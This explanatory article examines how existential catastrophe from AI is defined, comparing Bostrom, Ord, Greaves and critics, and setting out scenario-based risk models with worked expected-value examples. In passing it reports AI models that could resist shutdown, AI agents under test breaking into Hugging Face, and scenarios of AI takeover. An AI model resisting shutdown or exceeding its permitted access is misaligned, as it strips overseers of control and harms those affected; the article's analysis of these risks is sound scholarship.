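# Existential catastrophe from AI: how it is defined and how takeover, human-caused disaster and long-run trajectories relate to it

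## What an existential catastrophe is, and what a scenario-based risk model does

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Human extinction is the most familiar kind. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would usually count too, and many writers also include a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The term "existential risk", meaning the risk of such a catastrophe, appears to go back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a survey of how writers use these words. Researchers studying how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause such a catastrophe often build scenario-based models. They describe several possible courses of events, such as AI systems seizing control or people using AI to make a weapon,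 and ask how likely each one is and where it would end.

Writers still disagree about the exact definition, and a public argument among AI researchers in September 2026 showed how loosely people use the words. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced his resignation and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make an AI system do what its builders intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, without giving a probability, that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", in a post that appears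 in The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*.

Hubinger's event is clearly defined because it occurs only if everyone dies, but Marks's bracketed phrase sets no clear boundary. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked "what outcomes are *similarly* bad to human extinction?" The term "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is also ambiguous. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

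An estimate of the probability of doom can depend on what counts as doom. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated the podcaster Prakash Narayanan, who gave a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050 but put the probability of doom by that date at "literally zero". These answers are consistent only if the replacement does not count as doom. Someone who accepted the 5% estimate but thought that no human would survive such a change would have to give doom a probability of at least 5%.

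### Risk, catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

An existential risk is the possibility of an existential catastrophe. A laboratory creates an existential risk when it stores a pathogen able to kill everyone, but the catastrophe happens only if the pathogen gets out and does so. Specialists blur this distinction. Convergence Analysis cites a model of dangerous pathogen research by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each resulting global pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that is the chance of creating a chance of catastrophe. Beard and colleagues complained that a reader cannot be sure whether the figure refers to pandemics that kill everybody or to pandemics that merely might. The second reading makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries at least some small danger of extinction.

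A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover. If a pandemic killed one person in five and wrecked the world economy for fifty years, and the survivors' grandchildren then rebuilt, it would be among the worst things ever to happen but not existential, because humanity's long-term future would remain open. The pandemic would be existential if it killed everyone or if the survivors could never rebuild. Convergence Analysis found people using "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably and advised against it, because every definition of global catastrophic risk it had collected covers far more than existential risks.

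Extinction ends the human species. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to influence their collective future, whether or not they die. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described both in the interview on which NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* is based. In his slow version, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, and the same thing happens at every level of firms, governments and universities. People lose their abilities through lack of use, and machines end up running civilisation without anyone having to die. In his fast version, the machines conclude that humans are a threat and annihilate them.

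Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the BBC that September that if you want to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence, you should ask a chicken. Benthall repeats the remark and observes that a warning of this kind concerns a different loss from the one in the extinction headlines. Chickens are nowhere near extinct, but they have no say in what happens to them. Such disempowerment could also happen to humans without any single dramatic event. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by Convergence Analysis, has written that as the world goes off the rails, there may be no discrete point at which people agree that it has. Whether disempowerment alone amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on the definition and on what happens afterwards.

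### Expected value and conditional probability

Two ideas from probability theory recur throughout the subject. The expected value of an uncertain future is the average of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Put the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 100 and take some invented figures: a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, which for simplicity scores 0; a 40% chance of a mediocre future worth 50; and a 40% chance of a very good one worth 90. Then the expected value is

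0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 56.

The average over the cases without a catastrophe is 56 ÷ 0.8 = 70. This second figure is the expected value of the future if no existential catastrophe happens, and it measures the long-run trajectory, which is the course of civilisation over the very long term. A policy could raise the total of 56 by making the catastrophe less likely or by making the mediocre future better. An analyst who tracked only the probability of catastrophe would miss the second kind of improvement.

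Benthall similarly defines risk as the probability of a hazard (H) multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it (E) and by how vulnerable that is to the hazard (V), so R = H × E × V. The result is an expected loss, whereas Hubinger's figure is only a probability. A 1% chance of losing a village and a 1% chance of losing a continent are therefore the same risk in Hubinger's sense but very different risks in Benthall's.

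A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If 20 of 100 equally likely futures contain an AI takeover, and 10 of those 20 end in an existential catastrophe, then the probability of catastrophe given a takeover is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The overall probability of a takeover that ends in catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%.

People easily confuse conditional and unconditional probabilities. Russell told NDTV that the heads of the large AI companies put substantial odds on extinction "if they succeed in their project" of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Those odds are conditional on the companies succeeding. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline but no such condition. Comparing them would require an estimate of how likely the companies are to succeed within the decade.

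### The three layers of a model

Much of the criticism of p(doom) concerns where the numbers come from. Hinton, who has given estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is just reporting a "gut feeling", according to Scribner. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cites Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, as saying that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research institute RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

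Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the constructive demand that analysts examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each claim. Scenario-based models are an attempt to do this. They list the assumptions separately, so a virologist can correct the one about viruses without needing a view on machine intelligence, though listing the assumptions doesn't make them testable. The models' components fall into three layers.

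| Layer | What it describes | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions | The state of the technology and of the society around it | How well aligned are AI systems? How easily can people misuse them? |
| Scenarios | Courses of events that can lead to a final outcome | Does an AI takeover happen? A human-caused disaster? Lock-in? |
| Final outcomes | What the model ultimately measures | Does an existential catastrophe happen? If not, how good is the future? |

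Background conditions harm nobody by themselves, but they make the scenarios more or less likely. Anthropic wrote about two of them in its October 2026 filing for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that its models could "resist shutdown", a matter of alignment, and that bad actors could use them to develop weapons, a matter of misuse. The scenarios are not independent of each other, because one condition can affect several at once. For example, if a company monitors its AI agents poorly, both a misaligned system and a terrorist with a stolen password can do harm more easily.

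Conditions also change, so an estimate needs a date. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, Scribner notes. Hubinger said that current models pose "low" risk, according to International Business Times, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve their own successors. This is consistent with his figure for the decade.

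In the middle layer, an AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, suddenly or gradually. In a human-caused disaster, people remain in control of AI but use it, deliberately or recklessly, to do vast harm. These match the broad paths Scribner describes, in which humans either lose control of AI or weaponise it. Lock-in means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become so entrenched that they last indefinitely. One route to lock-in is a human seizure of power, in which a person or small group uses AI to take lasting control of a state or the world.

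Some actual events are harder to classify. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* treats the break-in as an example of what people who fear a loss of control have long worried about. The columnist in the same newspaper who quoted Vermeer blamed the humans, because OpenAI had deliberately disabled the guardrails that would have prevented it. A layered model can include both accounts, with the disabled guardrails as a background condition and the agents' actions as part of the scenario, which stopped well short of a takeover.

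### Why a scenario is not an outcome

The value of the future after an AI takeover depends on what the AI systems do and whether humans regain control. The systems might kill everyone, keep people alive and comfortable but powerless, or run the world in a way that most people would come to think tolerable or even good. Extinction would count as an existential catastrophe on almost any definition (the exceptions involve successors that we would be glad to be replaced by). If humans regained control after some years, the long-run future might be nearly intact. An existential catastrophe can also happen without a takeover. One example that Convergence Analysis draws from the philosopher Toby Ord is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, in which nobody seizes power or dies.

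A human-caused disaster likewise need not lead to extinction. According to the L.A. Times column, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues examined three threats, nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate, and concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints to bring it about. An attack that killed hundreds of millions could therefore be far more likely than one that killed everybody. A forecaster who treats a scenario and the catastrophe as the same thing assumes, probably without noticing, that the probability of the catastrophe given the scenario is 100%.

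Separating the layers also makes it easier to see what the optimists deny. Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, thinks people can retain control through appropriate rules, which is a claim about background conditions. Narayanan argues that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. If he is right, a takeover is unlikely even when some systems are badly aligned. Vermeer's point about constraints applies to the last step, from disaster to extinction, so a person could accept it and still expect machines to end up in charge.

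In late 2026, investors and governments have to make decisions based on these words. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Nolan (2026) covered the same filing under the headline *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, which refers only to the narrower event of extinction. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, has called for a moratorium on training the most advanced models. A government might well answer him differently depending on whether it expects extinction, a disaster that people can recover from, or a slow loss of control.

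## Definitions based on extinction and lost potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. This is easy to understand, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, advise writers to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. But as a definition of existential catastrophe, it includes a kind of extinction that would not be a disaster and leaves out some of the worst things that could happen to people who survive.

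Humanity will die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves concludes that only premature extinction matters. If humanity lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

The definition also shouldn't depend on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, because our descendants could evolve into a new species without anyone losing anything. Greaves therefore asks why human extinction would be worse than the extinction of most other animals. She points to humans' unusually high capacity for well-being and to their intelligence, which lets them develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. A successor with both features could carry on what we value, so her best version of the extinction definition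 is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" covers people who have moved to other planets and excludes aliens, whose survival would not make up for the loss of everything that began here.

Even this version is too narrow. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors barely subsist off the land forever, climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently. None of these makes extinction come sooner, but in each the future contains far less well-being than it could have.

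### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reached the wider concept by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if the harm kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. Bostrom also counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner, so a global terminal risk need not involve death. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He formally defines them as threats that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

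These definitions depend heavily on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover. It could still be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

In 2013 Bostrom revised the wording. Under the new definition, a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" end, or could permanently destroy most of that life's potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" accounts for extinction being inevitable eventually, while "desirable" makes explicit that the definition depends on values. He also rebuilt his classification around technological maturity, roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that is physically achievable. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of this whole approach, Cremer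 and Kemp (2024) summarise the four classes of 2013, which correspond approximately to the four Bostrom named in 2002.

| Class in 2013 | Name in 2002 | What happens | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before reaching technological maturity | A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills everyone |
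| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses or stops progressing | A world government uses AI surveillance to prevent rebellion and forbids new technology for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Shriek | Civilisation reaches maturity in a form that is bad or nearly worthless and beyond repair | A small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence, and the future reflects only that group's values |
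| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Civilisation reaches maturity in good shape and later ruins its prospects | AI probes that copy themselves compete to settle space, and those that spend everything on making more probes crowd out the rest |

The examples of the mathematical problem and the small group come from Bostrom. His example of stagnation was a world government with advanced surveillance or mind control, and his example of ruination drew on an argument about self-replicating colonisers. In the table's examples of stagnation and ruination, AI has the main role instead.

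Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek in 2002, because his paper classifies risks by outcome and one cause can have several outcomes. An AI system with faulty goals that seizes power might kill everyone, which would be a bang, or it might build a lasting civilisation that contains almost nothing anyone would want, which would be a shriek. Bostrom thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability and wanted strategists to take them seriously.

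### Ord's definition and his three classes

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction needs no separate mention because it destroys that potential too. Ord describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and classifies catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

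In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. An AI version might begin with a war in which automated weapons escalate faster than any general can follow. His example of dystopia was "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has enslaved people across the globe. AI could enforce such a regime's control. The mathematical superintelligence in the table would be an example of his first class.

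People can also choose a dystopia. One of Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, is a world where we deliberately replace ourselves with something, "such as machines incapable of feeling", without realising that it is much less valuable.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. His estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe within a century includes cases where the damage becomes unavoidable in that century but arrives later. If an AI system took irreversible control in 2040 and humans died out in 2300, Ord would date the catastrophe to 2040.

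### What "humanity" covers

Neither Bostrom nor Ord limits his definition to the biological human species. Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and has written that a species could modify itself beyond recognition without suffering any catastrophe. Ord focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Another post by Convergence Analysis quotes him as adding that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. AI successors could therefore be included under both definitions.

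Whether a particular AI successor would count is harder to settle. The test in Ord's remark is moral agency, the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. Greaves looks for both intelligence and the capacity for well-being. A machine that reasoned well about right and wrong but felt nothing could conceivably pass Ord's test and fail Greaves's. Ord's example of the unfeeling machines suggests that handing them the future might be a catastrophe even if they were moral agents. However, Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if AI systems that felt nothing replaced us and then created large numbers of other beings whose lives went very well.

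This also makes Bostrom's mathematical superintelligence hard to classify. The machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, then Earth-originating intelligent life still exists after the machine has killed every human, and the extinction clause of Bostrom's definition does not apply. The clause about lost potential does apply, because a solar system turned into a calculator realises almost none of its earlier potential. That clause may therefore be needed even for some cases in which everybody dies. Narayanan, who did not count the replacement of human bodies by silicon as doom, was in effect making a judgement about lost potential.

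Other intelligent beings might also exist or evolve without us. A new species could arise on Earth after our extinction, or aliens could settle the regions of space that we would otherwise have reached. Convergence Analysis considers defining existential catastrophe as the loss of all potential for value in the universe, but prefers to define it by the potential of "humanity (or its 'descendants')". Under this definition, an existential catastrophe might in theory turn out not to be so bad, if other beings made good use of the space we left.

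### Two totalitarian regimes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord test the definitions on two imaginary regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes control of the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and the last humans die.

Under the extinction definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that most of the damage was done when the regime locked itself in, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. An adviser who cared only about extinction would recommend better food stores and might say nothing about the coup. Bostrom's definition places the catastrophe at the takeover, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree with that placement because the takeover was when humanity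 permanently lost its potential for a desirable future.

In the second example, a totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. It is unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. If it is not, the term excludes the sort of event that we should try to prevent for the same reasons as existential catastrophes. If it is, and humanity later escapes and recovers, we have to say that a permanent loss of potential turned out not to be permanent.

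People living under such a regime would face the same difficulty. Bostrom's ten-year Reich differs from an existential catastrophe only in that it ends, and in the third year nobody knows that it will. AI makes the example more realistic, since automated surveillance is one of the few things that might keep a dictatorship in place for centuries, but the inhabitants still wouldn't know whether theirs was permanent.

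Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to treating potential as something that humanity either has or lacks. The regime in their second example reduces it without eliminating it. In his later book, Ord keeps "potential" but says that its destruction may be "nearly complete", with "some remote chance of recovery" left. He leaves the threshold vague on purpose. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people do escape, but if it is one in four, careful readers could disagree. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed measuring the loss in expected value instead, and Greaves argues that the most plausible reading of "potential" is equivalent to this.

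### The objection that lost potential builds in a philosophy

Cremer and Kemp, who themselves study global catastrophes, make the more basic objection that nobody can say what potential has been lost without first saying what the future ought to contain. They argue that the field's leading writers have answered this question with beliefs that few people share. They call these beliefs the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three parts. Transhumanism holds that moving beyond present human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, so extra happy lives always make the world better. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the far future.

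In Bostrom's work the three beliefs support one another. If technology allows richer lives and vastly more of them, and every such life counts equally, then almost all the value at stake is in the future. Cremer and Kemp cite his estimate that a civilisation spread across space could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. Given that estimate, failing to reach technological maturity seems an immense loss even if nobody alive suffers from it.

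Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this future is an existential catastrophe, like a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp say that treating the two as morally equivalent would strike many people as wrong. Bostrom's defenders can answer that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, just as stealing bread and robbing a bank are both theft. But it is still fair to ask who decided that the billion peaceful years belong among the outcomes to prevent.

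Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the underlying views are rare is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be fewer still. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. That survey covered only people who had joined a transhumanist organisation, so it doesn't show how many others would agree with them, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows.

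Ord's definition avoids some of this by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this order is impossible, because we can't tell whether we are safe until we know what would count as a threat. They also think the details of Ord's definition still reflect techno-utopian values. For example, Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but they see no reason why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality has to agree. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because he states his values openly and readers can therefore reject them.

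The dispute has practical consequences for AI. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet Cremer and Kemp point out that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe and does not recommend stopping or delaying its development. His definition doesn't require this advice, since someone could accept the definition, judge the research hopeless, and call for a halt. But the definition also covers giving up technological progress for good, so a world that permanently banned advanced AI might avoid one existential catastrophe by entering another. Someone who would be content with the billion peaceful years would not have this reason to oppose a ban.

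*Calamity Theory*, a critique from the humanities, argues that Bostrom defines existential catastrophe too narrowly. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocide already fits his description of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because people who commit it try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. Bostrom classifies genocide as terminal but local, and so not existential. Whether he is right depends on whether humanity's potential is a single total, which other peoples could make up, or includes the particular ways of life that were destroyed.

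### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that every definition of a catastrophe involves a value judgement, even the one based on extinction. Bostrom admits that his class of bangs assumes that being alive is no worse than not being alive. Greaves lists several views on which premature extinction might not be very bad, or bad at all. Some philosophers doubt that an outcome can be bad if it is worse for nobody. Others think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us.

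Cremer and Kemp have a partial answer. They want to separate the scientific study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of whether it would be bad, and a virologist can estimate the chance that a pathogen kills everyone without a theory of value. But somebody still has to decide whether this estimate deserves money and attention, and whose extinction to study. Cremer and Kemp choose *Homo sapiens*, which makes the research more tractable but counts replacement by happy and wise descendants as extinction. They concede that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden. They can reasonably demand that analysts state their values, and the first reply gives no reason to refuse.

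People with very different moral views agree about the central cases. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the billions of people who would never be born. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be bad would call a permanent, technologically enforced tyranny an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they suggest that researchers specify dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Such a tyranny would surely be among them, and people can want to prevent it without being total utilitarians or having any view about simulated minds.

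The definition classifies events by whether they ruin the long-term future. It doesn't specify how much people today should sacrifice to prevent such events, so someone who gives priority to people alive now can use it too. It therefore doesn't contain strong longtermism, contrary to what Cremer and Kemp suggest.

These replies are much weaker for permanent stagnation. In 2002 Bostrom defined a crunch as the permanent thwarting of humanity's potential to become "posthuman", even though human life continues. This definition assumes a transhumanist value that people need not accept just because they agree about tyranny or extinction. Ord defends including a stalled civilisation by comparing it to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately but loses a great deal. The comparison will persuade people who already think that humanity is at an early stage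 of its development, but not those who think that a fair and peaceful society has what it needs.

Almost everyone would count enslavement by an AI-equipped dictator as a flawed realisation, but Bostrom says that nobody can tell which futures belong in this class without knowing what is desirable. For example, if we want people alive now to enjoy a posthuman future, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now could be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of them would have died first. He leaves that question unresolved. People who disagree about such cases will also disagree about how to apply his well-known advice to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, because he defines an acceptable outcome as one without an existential catastrophe.

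A risk model can reduce confusion between definitions by giving a separate probability for each class of outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a 4% probability of extinction, 2% of unrecoverable tyranny and 3% of permanent but comfortable stagnation, and that these outcomes are mutually exclusive. Under Bostrom's definition, the total probability of existential catastrophe is 9%, but a reader who doesn't consider the stagnation catastrophic would put it at 6%. Reporting the 9% as the chance of human extinction would more than double the model's figure. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly made this mistake with Ord's estimate of one in six.

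## Definitions based on expected value

A modeller who gives extinction, tyranny and stagnation separate probabilities still has to decide how bad a tyranny must be to count. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and calls an event an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as that or worse. Badness here can be measured as either the value that humanity actually loses or the value that people should expect it to lose.

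### Value actually lost

In the simpler version, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because this is a difference between two prospects, there is no need to decide what a future worth exactly zero would look like. The pleasures of aliens who never meet us cancel out because they occur in both prospects.

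Under this definition, as with Bostrom's ten-year Reich, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship that looked almost certain to last collapses after twenty years and civilisation recovers, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, though people were right to see an existential risk.

A harmless act can also count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines helping somebody across a road. This slightly changes which people are later born and, through an unforeseeable chain of events, leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Helping the pedestrian counts as an existential catastrophe because it caused the loss of most of the future's value.

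Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless. It gives us no reason to spend money on keeping people from crossing roads, since refusing to help could just as easily lead to disaster. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the Boxing Day tsunami, would avoid the result, but it would also exclude the standard examples. Most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship comes in the centuries after the takeover, and most of the harm from extinction is the loss of the future that would have followed.

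Another way is to count only consequences that follow fairly predictably. This excludes the road-crossing, but it makes the definition depend on what people could foresee. Greaves thinks it may then be more natural to define the catastrophe by expected value from the start.

### The formula and its threshold

Greaves takes up the proposal by Cotton-Barratt and Ord to measure the loss in expected value, specifies that this means the expected value of humanity's future, and turns the definition into a formula. An event C qualifies if

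E(now) − E(given C) > α × (E(now) − E(given immediate extinction)).

E stands for expected value and α (alpha) for a large fraction below 1. The left-hand side is how much expected value C removes, and the bracket on the right is how much immediate extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind this vagueness, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

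An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. In it, humanity's present prospects are worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction within a few hundred years is as good as a guarantee of the second. Similarly, a future worth 40 in this example is as good as a 40% chance of keeping our present prospects and a 60% chance of extinction.

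Now suppose a dictatorship takes over. The future is worth 2 if it lasts, but there is a 1% chance that people overthrow it and recover everything. The expected value after the takeover is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

Humanity has lost 97.02 of its 100 points, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. If the dictator is milder and the future under the regime is worth 40, the same calculation gives an expected value of 40.6, a loss of 59.4 points. This takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

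Such intermediate cases would matter little if nearly all plausible futures were either very good or almost worthless. Bostrom has said that the concept is less useful if the value of possible futures varies continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that it may well, since a permanent world dictator could want anything and the society he created could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best. Definitions also differ in how much must be lost. Convergence Analysis would reword Ord's definition to require the destruction of the "vast majority" of humanity's potential, while Forethought's *better futures* refers to a "near-total loss of value". The milder dictatorship would not meet at least the stricter of these definitions. *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends paying attention to decisions that change the future's expected value by as little as 0.1%, though it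 doesn't call all such changes existential catastrophes.

The fraction is a share of the expected value remaining just before the event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that if a totalitarian regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. In the example of the harsh dictatorship, however, the end of that hope lowers the expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, which is too small to qualify at either threshold. If life under the regime were worth 0 instead of 2, the expected value would fall from 1 to 0. That loss would qualify, even though it is only a hundredth of what humanity had before the takeover. Counting existential catastrophes without recording their size would then treat the takeover and the later loss of hope as equal.

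The formula also goes wrong for anyone who thinks that extinction would be an improvement. Suppose someone expects so much suffering that the future is worth −10, while extinction is still worth 0. With α at 90%, the right-hand side is −9. An event that changes nothing makes the left-hand side 0, which is greater than −9, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that halves the expected suffering. Greaves says that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, and that people who deny this need a different benchmark. For example, someone who denies it because humans harm animals could use the value of human lives alone.

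Definitions based on expected value also have a problem if the expected value doesn't exist. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers people who add up value impartially and judge prospects by their expected value. Their approach fails if possible futures resemble the Pasadena game, an imaginary gamble in which increasingly rare outcomes bring increasingly large gains and losses. The average of these gains and losses depends on the order in which they are added, so there is no single expected value for an event to reduce. Greaves allows people to replace expected value with whatever rule they prefer for uncertain prospects, but that rule would have to give an answer in such cases.

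### Why learning of a catastrophe is not a catastrophe

Greaves uses evidential probabilities in the formula. An event's evidential probability is how likely it is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. The same event can therefore qualify as an existential catastrophe relative to one person's evidence but not another's.

"Given C" has to refer to a calculation in which we take the probabilities as they are now and suppose that C occurs. If it meant waiting until C happens and seeing how far the probabilities move, extinction would not count as a loss, because nobody would be left with any evidence. There are two ways to suppose that C occurs, and Greaves illustrates the difference with a case she calls "secret lock-in".

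Suppose a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people have good reason to hope that it will succeed within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictatorship's inner circle knows. People then discover the truth. Intuitively, the takeover was the existential catastrophe, and people only learned about it later.

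Conditioning, the standard way to update on evidence, gives a different answer. It discards every possibility in which the discovery does not happen and scales up the rest. Suppose, with invented figures again, that people living under the regime give a 10% probability to its being permanent. The future is worth 2 if it is and 60 if it isn't, so the expected value is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 60 = 54.2.

Convincing evidence of permanence would raise the 10% to, say, 95%. The expected value given the discovery is then

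0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.9.

This is a fall of about 91%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%.

Counterfactual imaging means supposing that the discovery occurs while holding fixed everything it doesn't cause. Finding a document about the regime's AI does not make the regime more permanent. So the possibilities in which the regime is fragile keep their 90% probability, but in them people now find convincing but false evidence. The expected value stays at 54.2, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

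A barometer works the same way. A falling needle is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring one. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that in a standard kind of causal model, the probabilities that result from such an intervention are imaging probabilities. (They can also be written as conditional probabilities, as his title indicates, so the contrast here is with ordinary conditioning on the discovery.)

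Greaves borrows imaging from the theory of rational choice, where philosophers use it for Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both. Imaging belongs with causal decision theory, which treats the link between an act and its outcome as causal rather than merely evidential (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

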